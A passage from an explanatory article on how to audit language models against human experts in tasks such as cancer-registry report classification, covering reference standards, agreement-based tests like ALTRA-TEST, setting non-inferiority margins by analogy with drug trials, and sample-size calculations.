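The sample is small, though. A calculation that ignores the pairing puts the model between about 4 points worse and 27 points better than the upper physician figure at triage. The task was also narrower than some of the publicity suggested. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the model and the doctors gave blinded second opinions and did not make decisions in real time or manage patients. Still,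 an organisation planning an audit in 2026 should assume that its model may be better than its experts at some tasks, and choose a reference standard that can show it.

### Better answer keys

The closest match to a drug trial is to check answers against a later outcome, such as a biopsy result or the diagnosis at discharge. A cancer registry could check whether later hospital records or death certificates revealed a tumour that a reader had dismissed. Neither the model nor the registrar produces that evidence, so it can show that either was wrong. But it may take months to arrive, and it is missing for many people. The missing cases are not random, because doctors are less likely to order a biopsy for someone they consider healthy. Some questions have no later outcome. For example, whether a tumour is reportable depends on the registry's rules, and *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report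 Classification* (2026), a study of US cancer registries, notes that standards and state requirements keep changing.

Records that other clinicians have already checked can serve the same purpose. *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (2026) tested models on 1,113 reports about mouth cancer from a hospital in India. The reference standard was a clinical database that staff had filled in during routine care, without model output, and that a clinician and a pathologist had checked against the reports. The study excluded 58 reports that stated fewer than five of the 25 facts to be extracted. An audit of a model in daily use should include such reports, since the model will have to process them.

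Where no such record exists, a separate panel of experts can read every document. If three panel members are each right 98% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 99.9% of the time, so a perfect model would be marked wrong on only about 0.1% of documents. The expert being compared with the model must not sit on the panel, because they would help set the answers they are scored against. At a minute per reading, having three people read 1,506 reports adds 75 hours to the 25 needed for the comparison itself.

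Experts on a panel also disagree with each other. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues, 2025) examines two collections of brainwave recordings (EEGs) from newborn babies, in which three experts had marked seizures. In a collection from Helsinki, all three agreed on 91.5% of the recording time, but most of that was time when nobody saw a seizure. They disagreed on nearly half of the time that at least one expert marked as seizure, as did the experts in a collection from Cork. Some studies keep only the unanimous parts, which discards the material on which a model and an expert are most likely to differ. A majority vote keeps everything but treats a 2–1 split as settled. Joint discussion can resolve disputes, but it takes a lot of time and one or two people can dominate it.

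Adjudicating only the disagreements takes much less work. The difference in accuracy depends only on the discordant documents, and with two possible labels every disagreement is discordant. In the worked audit, adjudicators would have had to read 35 reports instead of 1,506 to get the correct difference of −0.33 points. But both accuracies would come out too high, because the 15 reports that both sides got wrong would count as correct. The model would appear to be right on 98.7% of reports instead of 97.7%, and the expert on 99.0% instead of 98.0%. With more than two possible labels, both sides can be wrong in different ways, so the adjudicators need to be free to reject both answers.

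The adjudicators should not know which answer came from the model, because their opinion of machines or of a colleague may influence them. They also have to be accurate, because random mistakes make the model and the expert look more alike. In the audit from the previous section, only the expert was right on 45 reports and only the model on 15. The difference was −1.99 points, and the model did not pass. If the adjudicators settle 30% of these disagreements wrongly, the expected counts become 36 and 24, the difference shrinks to −0.80, and the interval runs from −1.80 to +0.21, so the model passes because of their errors. Disagreements tend to be the hard cases, so a 30% error rate is plausible, and it may be worth having two adjudicators read each one.

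For an audit like the registry's, blinded adjudication of the disagreements is probably the best choice. It lets a model score higher than the experts if its answers are better, and it adds an hour or two of expert time.

### Tests that need no answer key

In some tasks, nobody can say what the right answer is, or the only people who could are the experts already in the comparison. Several tests for these cases check whether the model agrees with the experts about as well as the experts agree with each other, which requires at least two experts to label each document.

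The statistician Nancy Obuchowski developed an early version, the interchangeability test, for deciding whether one kind of medical image could replace another. In an audit, the test compares the probability that two experts agree on a document with the probability that the model and an expert agree on it. The model is interchangeable with the experts if the upper limit of the confidence interval for the drop in agreement from replacing one expert with the model is below the margin.

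This removes the 4-point penalty. Two registrars who are each 98% accurate agree on 96.1% of reports, and so do a registrar and a 98%-accurate model, so the difference is zero. A perfect model agrees with a registrar on 98%, and comes out ahead. With two labels and independent errors, the general rule is:

change in agreement = (2a − 1) × (m − a)

When the experts are 98% accurate, a 1-point loss in the model's accuracy lowers its agreement with them by 0.96 points, so agreement is a good substitute for accuracy. When the experts are only 80% accurate, a 5-point loss in the model's accuracy lowers agreement by 3 points. The margin for agreement therefore has to be smaller than the margin for accuracy, especially if the experts are unreliable.

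### The Alternative Annotator Test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) designed a test for researchers who want a language model to label data in place of people. The test needs at least three human annotators to label the same 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time. On each item, it compares how well the model's label matches the remaining annotators with how well the left-out person's label does. The item counts as +1 if the person is closer to the others, −1 if the model is closer, and 0 if they tie. With d̄ as the average of these values, s as their standard deviation and n as the number of items, the statistic is:

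t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

The model beats that annotator if t is low enough to be significant. The procedure repeats the calculation for the other annotators, with a correction for running several tests, and the model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Ties cancel out, as do documents that both sides get right in a paired audit. The quantity ε acts as a non-inferiority margin, but it represents the money and effort saved by not hiring people, so it is larger when the people are expensive. The usual value is 0.20 when experts do the labelling, 0.15 when skilled annotators do it and 0.10 when crowd workers do. In a clinical audit, the margin should instead be smaller when the comparators are experts. With ε at 0.20, 100 documents and three experts, a model could be further from the panel than each expert on 13 documents, be closer on none, and still pass. An audit with the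 registry's 2-point margin would need a far lower ε and many more documents.

On nine of the ten datasets Calderon and colleagues tested, at least one of six models passed with at least one wording of the instructions. Researchers have since used the method in other expert fields. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used it to choose models for grading law exam answers.

### The panel test based on TOST

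In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) used TOST in a "Statistical Turing Test", which checks whether a model can join a group of annotators without changing how closely their independent answers agree. They measured this inter-annotator agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

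The procedure computes alpha for the human group, then recomputes it with the model replacing each person in turn. It repeats these steps on hundreds of random resamples of the items (bootstrapping). TOST then tests whether the average alpha with the model is within a set margin of the human alpha. The margin is based on how much two separate groups of people differ.

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on 100 film ratings and 100 political statements. On the films, alpha was 0.199 with or without the model, and the model passed (p = 0.004). On the statements, alpha was 0.098 without the model and 0.100 with it, but the model failed (p = 0.155) because the results varied too much.

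The method has serious weaknesses for an audit. Its formula treats the number of resamples as a sample size, so adding resamples can lower the p-value without any new data. On the films, the p-values tended to fall as the number of resamples rose. The groups were also so large that one member barely affected agreement. When He and colleagues replaced people in the 43-person political group with random labels, alpha fell only from 0.098 to 0.090, a drop of about a quarter of the margin. Random labels still failed the test, even though they lowered agreement by less than the margin.

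### ALTRA-TEST

Both of these methods need the same people to label every item, but in a hospital or registry, different experts usually handle different documents. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement.

The new test needs at least three human labels per item, but doesn't need to know who gave them. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random resample of the items, and three human labels for each.
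2. Compute the agreement of these human labels, R_h, usually with Krippendorff's alpha.
3. Replace one of the three labels on each item with the model's label, and compute the agreement again, R_m.
4. Subtract to get the substitution gap, R_m − R_h. A positive gap means that the model agrees with the experts better than the person it replaced.
5. Add the margin to the gap, and repeat the whole procedure several hundred times.

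The model passes if at least 95% of the results are above zero. This is a non-inferiority test at the 5% level. The margin is adaptive, meaning that it depends on how much the people disagree:

margin = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − R_h)

The constant c is 0.1 by default, so the model may increase disagreement by at most 10%. The margin is 0.02 if human agreement is 0.80 and 0.06 if it is 0.40. The middle term adjusts for panel size, because replacing one label out of ten changes agreement less than replacing one out of three. In this term, k is the number of labels per item and k_c is the panel size for which c was chosen (three).

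Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The model passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs (35%), and in 95 when each model used its best instructions. None of the datasets consisted of clinical documents. One dataset, CIFAR-10H, has known correct answers, so it can be used to check the test itself. On that dataset, nine combinations of model and instructions were at least as accurate as the people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

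About 100 items were often enough in simulations with known answers. Models that were better than the people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200, while worse models passed less than 5% of the time. But whenever a model and the people differed in noise level (the share of labels replaced by random ones), the gap was at least 10 percentage points. An auditor who has to rule out a 2-point loss needs many more items.

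The default margin can also be stricter than it looks. If registrars are 98% accurate and 70% of reports are reportable, their alpha is about 0.91 and the margin is about 0.009. For a model with independent errors, this margin allows accuracy to fall by 0.6 percentage points, less than a third of the loss the registry was willing to accept. In a sample of a hundred reports, any two registrars would disagree on about four, far too few to detect so small a loss.

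Omar and colleagues also built an equivalence version, in which a model fails if it raises agreement by more than the margin. With the margin unchanged, the pass rate of better models fell from 0.984 to 0.030. In the earlier audit, a model 1.73 points ahead of the expert failed the two-sided test for the same reason, but the effect here is far more severe. The equivalence version also needs more data. With a slightly wider margin, models exactly as good as the people passed only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300. The equivalence test is useful only when more consistent labels would be a fault, for example in a study of how people's opinions vary.

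| Test | What it compares | Type of claim | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeability test | Agreement between two experts and between model and expert | Usually non-inferiority | At least two per document |
| Alternative Annotator Test | Model and each expert in turn, by closeness to the other experts | Non-inferiority | At least three people on the same 50–100 items |
| TOST-based panel test | Group agreement with and without the model | Equivalence | Two groups of at least two people, 80 or more items |
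| ALTRA-TEST | Agreement of three labels before and after replacing one | Non-inferiority | At least three per item, from any people, about 100 items or more |

### Which tests can recognise an expert

The choice of test can decide the result. Kljajic and colleagues compared nine versions of such tests for detecting seizures in newborns, a task with no objective truth. They simulated data with a known truth so that they could compare the tests fairly. Each simulated dataset had 30 raters. Between 1 and 29 of them were experts, and the rest made more errors. Each test compared every rater with the other 29. A good test should pass the experts and fail the others. The scores below give more weight to datasets with more experts, and a test that passed everyone would score 0.656.

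| Test passes a candidate who | Score across four sets of conditions |
|---|---|
| keeps up average agreement when replacing each rater (kappa) | 0.964–0.993 |
| does the same on a different agreement score (AC1) | 0.802–0.993 |
| keeps up agreement when replacing most of the raters | 0.849–0.926 |
| agrees with the majority vote about as well as raters agree with each other | 0.842–0.884 |
| keeps up agreement when replacing every single rater | 0.731–0.817 |
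| is no worse than the raters in pairwise comparisons | 0.658–0.690 |
| keeps up agreement when replacing at least one rater | 0.658–0.662 |

The test that required success against only one rater was almost worthless, because it passed nearly everyone. Requiring success against every rater rejected many real experts. The best test used the average across raters, with Fleiss' kappa, a measure much like Krippendorff's alpha. AC1 did as well as kappa when seizures and non-seizures were equally common, but much worse when seizures were rare. With more than about ten non-seizure samples for each seizure sample, AC1 could stay above 0.9 even if a rater missed every seizure, so auditors of a model that looks for rare findings should avoid it.

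Kljajic and colleagues then tried the tests on a seizure detector published in 2019, which an earlier study had found non-inferior to experts by another criterion. The detector clearly failed the average-kappa test, which required the lower limit for the change in agreement to be above −0.077. The limit was −0.176. But it passed the test that compares agreement with the majority vote. A developer free to choose the test afterwards could have reported either result, so the protocol has to name the test in advance.

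There are reasons not to take the ranking as final. Robert Hogan, a co-author, led the earlier paper that introduced the winning test. The simulated non-experts were inaccurate by design, and real clinicians differ in subtler ways. The winning test bases its margin on the sampling error in human agreement, so smaller studies have wider margins.

### Errors that the model and the experts share

A model can pass any of these agreement tests and still be wrong in the same places as the experts. If a registry's rules change and its registrars keep applying the old ones to one type of tumour, a model trained on their past decisions will do the same. The registrars and the model will then agree with one another on the wrong answer. This is a realistic risk for the British Columbia models because the registry's own staff labelled the reports they learned from. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that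 their test cannot detect shared errors. In their simulations, a bias common to the people and the model did not let more than 5% of worse models pass, but the test still did not reveal the people's own errors.

Agreement also depends on who the experts are. If human agreement is near zero, a model can match it by guessing. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, random labels began to pass the test when human agreement fell below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Even 0.2 is very low for clinical work. Agreement also does not distinguish a missed tumour from a false alarm.

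Adjudicating only the disagreements also misses errors that the model and the expert share, because nobody rereads the documents on which they agree. Auditors can catch some of these errors by mixing a random sample of the agreed documents with the disputed ones they send to the adjudicators. In the worked audit, 300 of the 1,471 agreed reports would take five hours to read and would contain about three shared errors. If the adjudicators found none in 300, the true rate of shared errors would probably be below 1%. This estimate still assumes that the adjudicators haven't learned the same mistake, so at least one should come from outside the organisation.

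## Setting the margin before the data are seen

Gondara and colleagues justified the British Columbia registry's 2-point margin only by writing that a difference of that size "would be acceptable to us". They did not explain why they chose 2 points rather than 1 or 5. The choice of margin can decide the result. In the earlier table of invented audits, the model with 26 and 10 discordant documents had an interval with a lower limit of −1.84 points, so it passed at a margin of 2 points but would have failed at 1.5.

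### How drug regulators justify a margin

Suppose an established drug has beaten placebo in past trials, and a new trial compares a new drug only with the established one. If the new drug is worse by as much as the established drug's whole effect, it is no better than placebo. The FDA calls that effect M1, and no sensible margin can exceed it. M2 is the part of M1 that doctors and patients could accept losing, and it is normally the trial's margin.

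The European Medicines Agency gives an example in its 2025 draft. Past trials put the established drug 13 points above placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 16. In the fixed-margin method, the cautious end of that interval, 10, is M1. If the new drug must preserve at least 60% of the effect, the margin is (1 − 0.6) × 10 = 4 points. In the new trial, the new drug is 5 points better than the established one, with an interval from −1 to 11. The lower end is above −4, so the new drug passes.

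The synthesis method combines the old and new trials in one calculation and has no margin in points. It tests directly whether the new drug keeps 60% of the established drug's effect:

estimate: 5 + 0.4 × 13 = 10.2

standard error: √(3.06² + 0.4² × 1.53²) = 3.12

Here 3.06 is the standard error of the new trial and 1.53 is that of the old ones. The interval runs from 4.1 to 16.3, entirely above zero, so the new drug passes again. The fixed-margin method is stricter because it uses the pessimistic end of both intervals. With a new trial of this precision, the new drug would have to be 2.0 points ahead to pass by the fixed-margin method, but only 0.9 points ahead to pass by synthesis. The agency might accept the synthesis method, with good reasons, for showing that a drug beats placebo, but it does not accept the method for showing that a loss is clinically tolerable, because that requires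 a margin in points that somebody can judge.

Both methods rely on the constancy assumption, which is that the established drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. If general care has improved and the drug's advantage over placebo has shrunk from 10 points to 3, a new drug that is 4 points worse than the established one is also worse than placebo, yet it lies at the margin. Preserving 60% of the effect protects against this only while the established drug's real advantage stays above 4 points.

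These rules were still a draft in August 2026, though the consultation had closed, according to the web page for the European Medicines Agency's *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). The new guideline is meant to replace the agency's 2005 guideline on choosing a margin.

### What takes the place of placebo

For the registry, the obvious candidate is eMaRC, the rule-based program, with nobody reading the reports it flags. The registry would then record all 127,000 flagged reports as reportable and be right about 70% of the time. Registrars are right 98% of the time, which adds 28 points, so M1 is 28 points of overall accuracy. Preserving 60% of M1 would give a margin of 11 points. The registry's margin of 2 points preserves 93%.

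The calculation can give too large a margin when it is applied to each kind of report separately. If nobody read the reports, every non-reportable one would be a false alarm, so the registrars' effect on those reports is 98 points (if their 98% holds for them too). Preserving 60% of that effect gives a margin of 39 points. The registry's first model, which failed, was 28 points behind on non-reportable reports and would have passed with this margin. The European Medicines Agency warns against this reasoning because a large effect over placebo does not make a large loss acceptable. A margin set as a percentage of the effect is not clinically justified unless somebody considers what losing that much would mean.

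For missed tumours there is no effect to preserve, because the flagged reports already include every reportable report that eMaRC caught, and a reader can only add misses by discarding some of them by mistake. By this measure the registrars do 2 points worse than the "placebo".

Other tasks have different stand-ins. If a model reads a backlog that nobody would otherwise have reached, the alternative is no review, so the model only has to do more good than harm. Diagnosis in an emergency department has no stand-in, because no hospital has figures for patients whom nobody tried to diagnose.

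Where an old system does exist, auditors can run it on the audited documents and measure its accuracy directly, so they don't have to assume that past figures still hold. The corresponding design in drug research is a trial with three arms (new drug, established drug and placebo), which the European Medicines Agency regards as scientifically ideal but often hard to justify ethically. Auditors don't face that ethical problem, because running an old program on the documents harms nobody.

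### Counting the harm

For missed tumours, then, the margin can rest only on a judgement of how much harm is acceptable, which is easier to make with counts than with percentages. A 2-point loss on the roughly 89,000 reportable reports that eMaRC flags each year is about 1,780 more missed reports. Registrars who are right 98% of the time already miss about 1,780, so a model exactly at the margin would be right 96% of the time but miss about 3,560, twice as many.

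When a report is missed, the registry may still find the tumour through hospital records or death certificates. These sources can recover only some of the losses, because registries learn of more than 90% of reportable tumours primarily from pathology laboratories, according to Gondara and colleagues. The losses would lower every count by about 2% if they were spread evenly, but they could remove a rare cancer from the province's statistics if they were concentrated in it.

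A 2-point loss is also large by the standard of newer systems. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* describes a model for the Kentucky cancer registry with a false negative rate of 0.3% and a false positive rate of 9.7%. At that false negative rate, British Columbia would miss about 270 reports a year. The comparison is rough because the two registries' reports differ, but the 2-point margin is nearly seven times the Kentucky model's false negative rate.

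The European Medicines Agency does not let a company planning a trial widen the margin, and so accept a bigger loss, because it expects its drug to be more convenient or less toxic. The company has to demonstrate such advantages, and regulators then weigh them against any loss. The Alternative Annotator Test, by contrast, allows a wider margin when the people the model replaces cost more. The agency's approach seems better for audits too. If a saving in work, such as the registry's 900 hours, has already widened the margin, managers are likely to count it again when they decide whether to deploy the model.

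### Points or ratios

The registry's margin is absolute, meaning a fixed number of percentage points. A relative margin instead limits the ratio of the model's error rate to the experts' error rate. Generic drugs have relative limits of 80% and 125%, and the last column of this table applies the 125% limit to error rates.

| Experts' accuracy | Experts' errors per 1,000 documents | Model's errors at a 2-point margin | Margin that allows 25% more errors |
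|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 5 | 25 | 0.125 points |
| 98% | 20 | 40 | 0.5 points |
| 90% | 100 | 120 | 2.5 points |
| 80% | 200 | 220 | 5 points |

A margin of two percentage points is modest when the experts are right 80% of the time, but when they are right 99.5% of the time, it allows the model almost five times as many errors as the experts make. Auditors don't know the experts' accuracy until the audit is over, and the European Medicines Agency notes that a margin may no longer be appropriate if the comparator performs differently than assumed.

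A relative margin limits a ratio that is hard to estimate precisely, because it depends on a small number of errors (the expert in the worked audit made 30). It also sets a looser standard when the experts perform badly. If the registrars are tired and make twice as many mistakes as usual, the model is allowed to make twice as many too.

A protocol can set both an absolute and a relative margin. Suppose the model must be no more than 1 percentage point less accurate than the registrars and must make no more than 1.5 times as many errors. If the registrars are 98% accurate, the two limits coincide. If they turn out to be 99.5% accurate, the relative margin tightens the limit to 0.25 points, and if they turn out to be 90% accurate, the absolute margin keeps it at 1 point.

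### Missed cases and false alarms

A single margin for overall accuracy treats a missed tumour and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose registrars correctly discard 90% of non-reportable reports and a model discards 98%, but the model catches 5 percentage points fewer of the reportable ones. The model then misses 4,450 more reportable reports a year than the registrars and raises 3,040 fewer false alarms. Its overall accuracy is only 1.1 points lower, so with a large enough sample it would pass at a 2-point margin.

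At a minute per report, each percentage point of accuracy lost on the 38,000 non-reportable reports adds about six hours of work a year for the registry, while each point lost on the reportable ones means it misses 890 reports. The registry's second system already favours catching tumours, and Gondara and colleagues call the resulting drop in accuracy on non-reportable reports an "acceptable loss", but their audit had only one margin.

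Separate margins for reportable and non-reportable reports would build that preference into the test. A registry might allow a 10-point loss on non-reportable reports, which means 3,800 extra false alarms and 63 hours of reading, but only a half-point loss on reportable ones, which means 445 more missed reports. The right margins depend on what the registry's data are for, and the people who use its statistics should help choose them. The number of documents an audit needs rises steeply as the margin shrinks.

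### Asking a panel

Experts can turn a judgement of harm into a number by voting. Rinderknecht, von Winning and colleagues (2024), in *Modification and Validation of the System Causability Scale Using AI-Based Therapeutic Recommendations*, used such a vote to plan CONCORDIA, a trial at two German hospitals. The trial will compare language models with tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. Raters score each recommendation on ten statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and divide the total by 50, so a perfect score is 1.0.

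In a pilot with 40 realistic but invented cases, the boards averaged 0.992 and ChatGPT-4 averaged 0.897, a gap of 0.095. The team then chose the margin by the Delphi method, in which a panel reaches a judgement over several rounds. A moderator proposed margins of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, and six panellists discussed what each would mean in five cases. In a secret ballot, each panellist gave two points to a first choice and one to a second. The margin of 0.15 received nine points, 0.1 received five, 0.05 three and 0.2 one. After a final discussion the panel agreed on 0.15, and the team planned a trial of 110 cases.

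This margin is much better documented than most, and the panel discussed clinical consequences. But all six panellists had co-written the study, and they voted after the pilot. Four of them had rated the pilot's recommendations, and the other two had settled the raters' disagreements. If the pilot's gap of 0.095 is the true gap, no trial could be expected to succeed with a margin of 0.05, and a margin of 0.1 would require more than 10,000 cases. So 0.15 was the smallest option that gave the trial a realistic chance. The panel may well have chosen it on clinical grounds alone, but nobody can check that now.

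The margin is also generous. One of the ten statements is that the recommendation is consistent with current clinical guidelines. A model that earned the lowest rating on that statement in every case, and full marks on the rest, would lose 0.08, which is well inside the margin. A margin on the average of ten statements limits harm poorly when one statement matters far more than the others. A better panel would include outside clinicians and patient representatives, whom the European Medicines Agency recommends consulting, and would vote before anyone had seen a pilot result.

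### Margins computed from the data

Liu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, avoided the judgement. They tested whether models could extract facts from four kinds of medical report as well as a trained medical student. They treated one human annotator's labels as correct and required the models to be non-inferior to a second annotator. A report counted as correct only if every extracted fact was correct.

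Liu and colleagues set each margin at the smallest value they could test with 80% power using the documents they had. This reverses the usual order, in which researchers choose a margin and then work out how many documents they need. The last column below shows the results of a textbook calculation that uses their published accuracies and ignores the pairing of the reports.

| Reports | Number in test set | Margin | Second annotator | Fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B | Lower end of 95% interval for the difference |
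|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast pathology | 294 | 6.3 points | 75.5% | 91.5% | +10.1 |
| Bone marrow | 218 | 5.9 points | 85.8% | 89.4% | −2.5 |
| Prostate MRI | 130 | 8.2 points | 83.1% | 91.5% | +0.4 |
| Kidney pathology | 72 | 13.5 points | 83.3% | 87.5% | −7.3 |

This method allows a model to be 13.5 points worse than a person on kidney reports but only 5.9 points worse on bone marrow reports, mainly because the kidney test set was small. Nothing suggests that errors about kidneys do less harm. The less evidence researchers collect, the more error they tolerate, which brings back the weakness of "no significant difference" that equivalence testing was supposed to remove.

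The European Medicines Agency writes that "it is not good practice to define an arbitrary achievable margin" when no feasible trial can rule out a clinically relevant difference. Researchers should instead admit that they cannot show non-inferiority to the expected standard.

The objection applies to only some of the results. On breast and prostate reports, the fine-tuned model would have passed even with a margin of zero. On bone marrow and kidney reports, it scored higher than the student but would have failed with a margin of 2 points, so those passes depend on the wide margins. Liu and colleagues also report that GPT-4 did not show non-inferiority on the kidney reports, with 80.6% against 83.3% (p = 0.09). The formula that reproduces the other three margins gives about 11 points for the kidney set, not 13.5. A simple test gives a p-value of about 0.10 with 11 points and just under 0.05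 with 13.5, so the paper may have used a different margin from the one it printed.

The backwards calculation is still worth doing before an audit. If it gives 6 points and the organisation can tolerate only 2, the audit is too small, and the organisation should enlarge it or not run it.

A margin can also be based on how much people disagree. He and colleagues had two separate groups of people label the same items, computed Krippendorff's alpha for each group, and multiplied the difference by a fraction such as 0.5 or 0.8. The rationale is that users already tolerate changes as large as the difference between two groups of people. But that difference is very unstable. Over ten runs, the margin for film ratings was 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.014, and the margin for political statements was 0.034 with a standard deviation of 0.030. If both groups happened to have the same alpha,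 the margin would be zero, which no model could meet.

A more basic objection is that human disagreement includes mistakes. When Liu and colleagues reviewed the disagreements between their two annotators, they attributed 48.7% to human error, such as confusing left and right, and 39.4% to real ambiguity in the reports. A margin based on all the disagreement would allow the model more error because the annotators made mistakes. ALTRA-TEST's adaptive margin has the same weakness, because it widens as human agreement falls. Human disagreement is more useful as an upper limit on the margin. If switching from one registrar to another changes accuracy by one percentage point, a much larger margin needs special justification.

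### Round numbers

Many margins are round numbers, including the registry's 2 points and the 10 points in the aortic dissection study. Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026), in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, chose 5 points in either direction. They gave five models 100 multiple-choice questions in English and Turkish, half from a published book and half newly written. They tested whether accuracy was equivalent across the two sources and the two languages, but did not compare the models with experts. If the models did better on the published questions, they might have memorised them.

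Before collecting any data, the team set the margin at 5 points, reasoning that a difference of fewer than one question in 20 is educationally negligible. The models got only 2.3% of the answers wrong. Accuracy was 1.4 points lower on the new questions than on the published ones, with a 90% interval from −4.1 to +1.3. This interval lay within the margin, so the two sources counted as equivalent, although the models got nearly twice as many new questions wrong (15 of 500, against 8 of 500 published ones). With a margin of 2 points, this comparison would have failed, while the comparison of languages, with an interval from −1.8 to +0.6, would still have passed.

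Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues acknowledge that the margin was broad for such a low error rate. They were right not to change it afterwards. Choosing a round number for the margin does little harm if planners first work out what it means at the error rate they expect. By 2026, planners should expect strong models to make few errors on questions of this kind.

### Limits computed after the fact

Researchers who have no margin can compute one from the results by finding the narrowest limits that contain the whole confidence interval. Zhang and Yang (2026) did this in *LLM-AS-A-JUDGE VERSION SHIFT*, a study of what happens when a new version of a language model takes over scoring research proposals. They call these limits "exclusion bounds" and state that they are not declarations of equivalence.

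In one experiment, researchers gave the old and new versions the same background facts to see whether the gap between their scores would close. The gap changed by 0.060 standard deviations, and the data ruled out changes of 0.143 or more. This is a legitimate finding that readers can compare with whatever margin they consider reasonable, but it does not establish equivalence, because nobody had decided beforehand that a change of 0.143 would be negligible. Every dataset has an exclusion bound, so a researcher who uses that bound as the margin will always find equivalence or non-inferiority. For example, the audit of 151 reports was inconclusive at a margin of 2 points, but with its bound as the margin it would show "non-inferiority within 2.9 points".

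Another of Zhang and Yang's experiments had a bound of 0.427. They read the result as inconclusive because no one could defend calling so large a difference negligible. The experiment was a planned replication of an effect they had noticed in an unplanned comparison. The original effect (+0.214) had looked statistically significant, but the replication gave −0.082.

Widening a margin after a failed test is worse than having no margin. In an audit of 1,506 reports, about 60 of them discordant, a model that is truly 2 points behind the experts passes a fixed 2-point margin about one time in forty. If the auditors respond to a failure by widening the margin to 3 points, the model passes about half the time.

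### What to record in advance

To prove that the data did not influence the margin, an audit needs a dated protocol that somebody outside the team can check. It should record:

- **The claim.** This means non-inferiority or equivalence, the order of subtraction, the kind of documents, and the measure for each test, such as the share of reportable reports caught.
- **The margin for each measure, with its reason.** The protocol should translate it into extra errors per year and into a multiple of the experts' errors. It should also name the people who chose it and any pilot results they had seen.
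- **The experts' assumed accuracy.** If the real figure may turn out quite different, the rule for dealing with that belongs here too, for example a limit on the ratio of errors.
- **The reference standard,** including who adjudicates and what they can see.
- **The analysis:** the level of each one-sided test, the method for the confidence interval, the number of documents, and the treatment of documents that the model or an expert failed to answer.
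- **The system under test,** down to the model version, the instructions it receives and any threshold.

Before each of six stages, Zhang and Yang froze the instructions, settings and analysis code and stored a digital fingerprint of the files so that any later change would be detectable. They still made seventeen amendments, but logged each one before looking at the results it affected. They also listed every test as planned or exploratory, including the ones that failed.

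## How many documents: which drug trial formulas carry over

The protocol must also set how many documents the experts will read. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends calculating this number before comparing systems, but notes that the supply of cases, time and money often limits it. The British Columbia registry calculated that it needed 1,506 reports, using a formula for drug trials with two separate groups of patients. But in its audit the model and the experts read the same reports, so the right number depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

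### Where 1,506 comes from

Gondara and colleagues took the formula from Zhong (2009), in *How to Calculate Sample Size in Randomized Controlled Trial?*, a short guide for people planning drug trials:

N = 2 × ((z for α + z for β) / δ)² × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the accuracy expected on both sides, α is the type I error rate and β is the type II error rate. Each z is the number of standard errors that a chance deviation exceeds in one direction with the stated probability. It is 1.96 for 2.5%, 1.64 for 5% and 1.28 for 10%.

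The formula follows from the lower test. Suppose the model reads one group of N documents and the experts read a separate group of N. Each measured accuracy has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Because the groups are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √(2p(1 − p)/N).

To pass the lower test, the observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors above −δ. If the two sides are equally accurate, the observed difference will fall more than 1.96 standard errors below zero in only 2.5% of audits. An equally accurate model therefore passes 97.5% of the time if the distance from −δ to zero has room for both stretches:

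δ = (1.96 + 1.96) × √(2p(1 − p)/N)

Solving for N gives Zhong's formula. The registry set δ at 0.02 and p at 0.98. It split its 5% type I error rate between the two ends, so both z values were 1.96:

N = 2 × (3.92 / 0.02)² × 0.98 × 0.02 = 1,506

Zhong defines N as the size of each group, so a drug trial with these inputs would need 3,012 patients. The registry used a single group of 1,506 reports, which both sides read.

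### Power for a two-sided claim

The registry required 97.5% power, which 1,506 reports provide for a claim of non-inferiority. But the registry claimed equivalence, and an equivalence audit fails if the interval extends past either margin. Even if the model is exactly as accurate as the registrars, the 95% interval will extend below −2 points by chance in 2.5% of audits and above +2 points in another 2.5%, so the power is 95%.

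To allow for both kinds of failure, the planner has to use the z for β/2 instead of β. Flight and Julious make this change in their formula for equivalence trials, as do Sealed Envelope's free online *Power (sample size) calculators*. The change raises the second z from 1.96 to 2.24, and the registry would have needed 1,730 reports.

The registry's figure would be almost right if its team used a 90% interval. Each one-sided test would then have a 5% error rate, and 1,506 reports would give 97.7% power for equivalence. But using that interval would also double the risk of accepting a model that is 2 points worse.

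Recent work on language models uses the same shortcut. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) calculated how many test questions a developer needs to show that a compressed model, which takes up less memory, is equivalent to the original. Singh's tables use a 2-point margin, a 5% error rate per test and a target power of 80%. But the formula uses the z-value for β instead of β/2, so the power of an equivalence test is only 60% when there is no true difference. Singh gives 2,164 questions for a typical compressed model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Using β/2 raises that to about 3,000.

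The registry could also have chosen lower power. At 90%, a common choice in drug trials, it would have needed 1,030 reports for non-inferiority or 1,274 for equivalence. The non-inferiority audit would have cut the registrars' reading by almost a third, but an equally accurate model would have had a one-in-ten chance of failing.

### When both sides read the same documents

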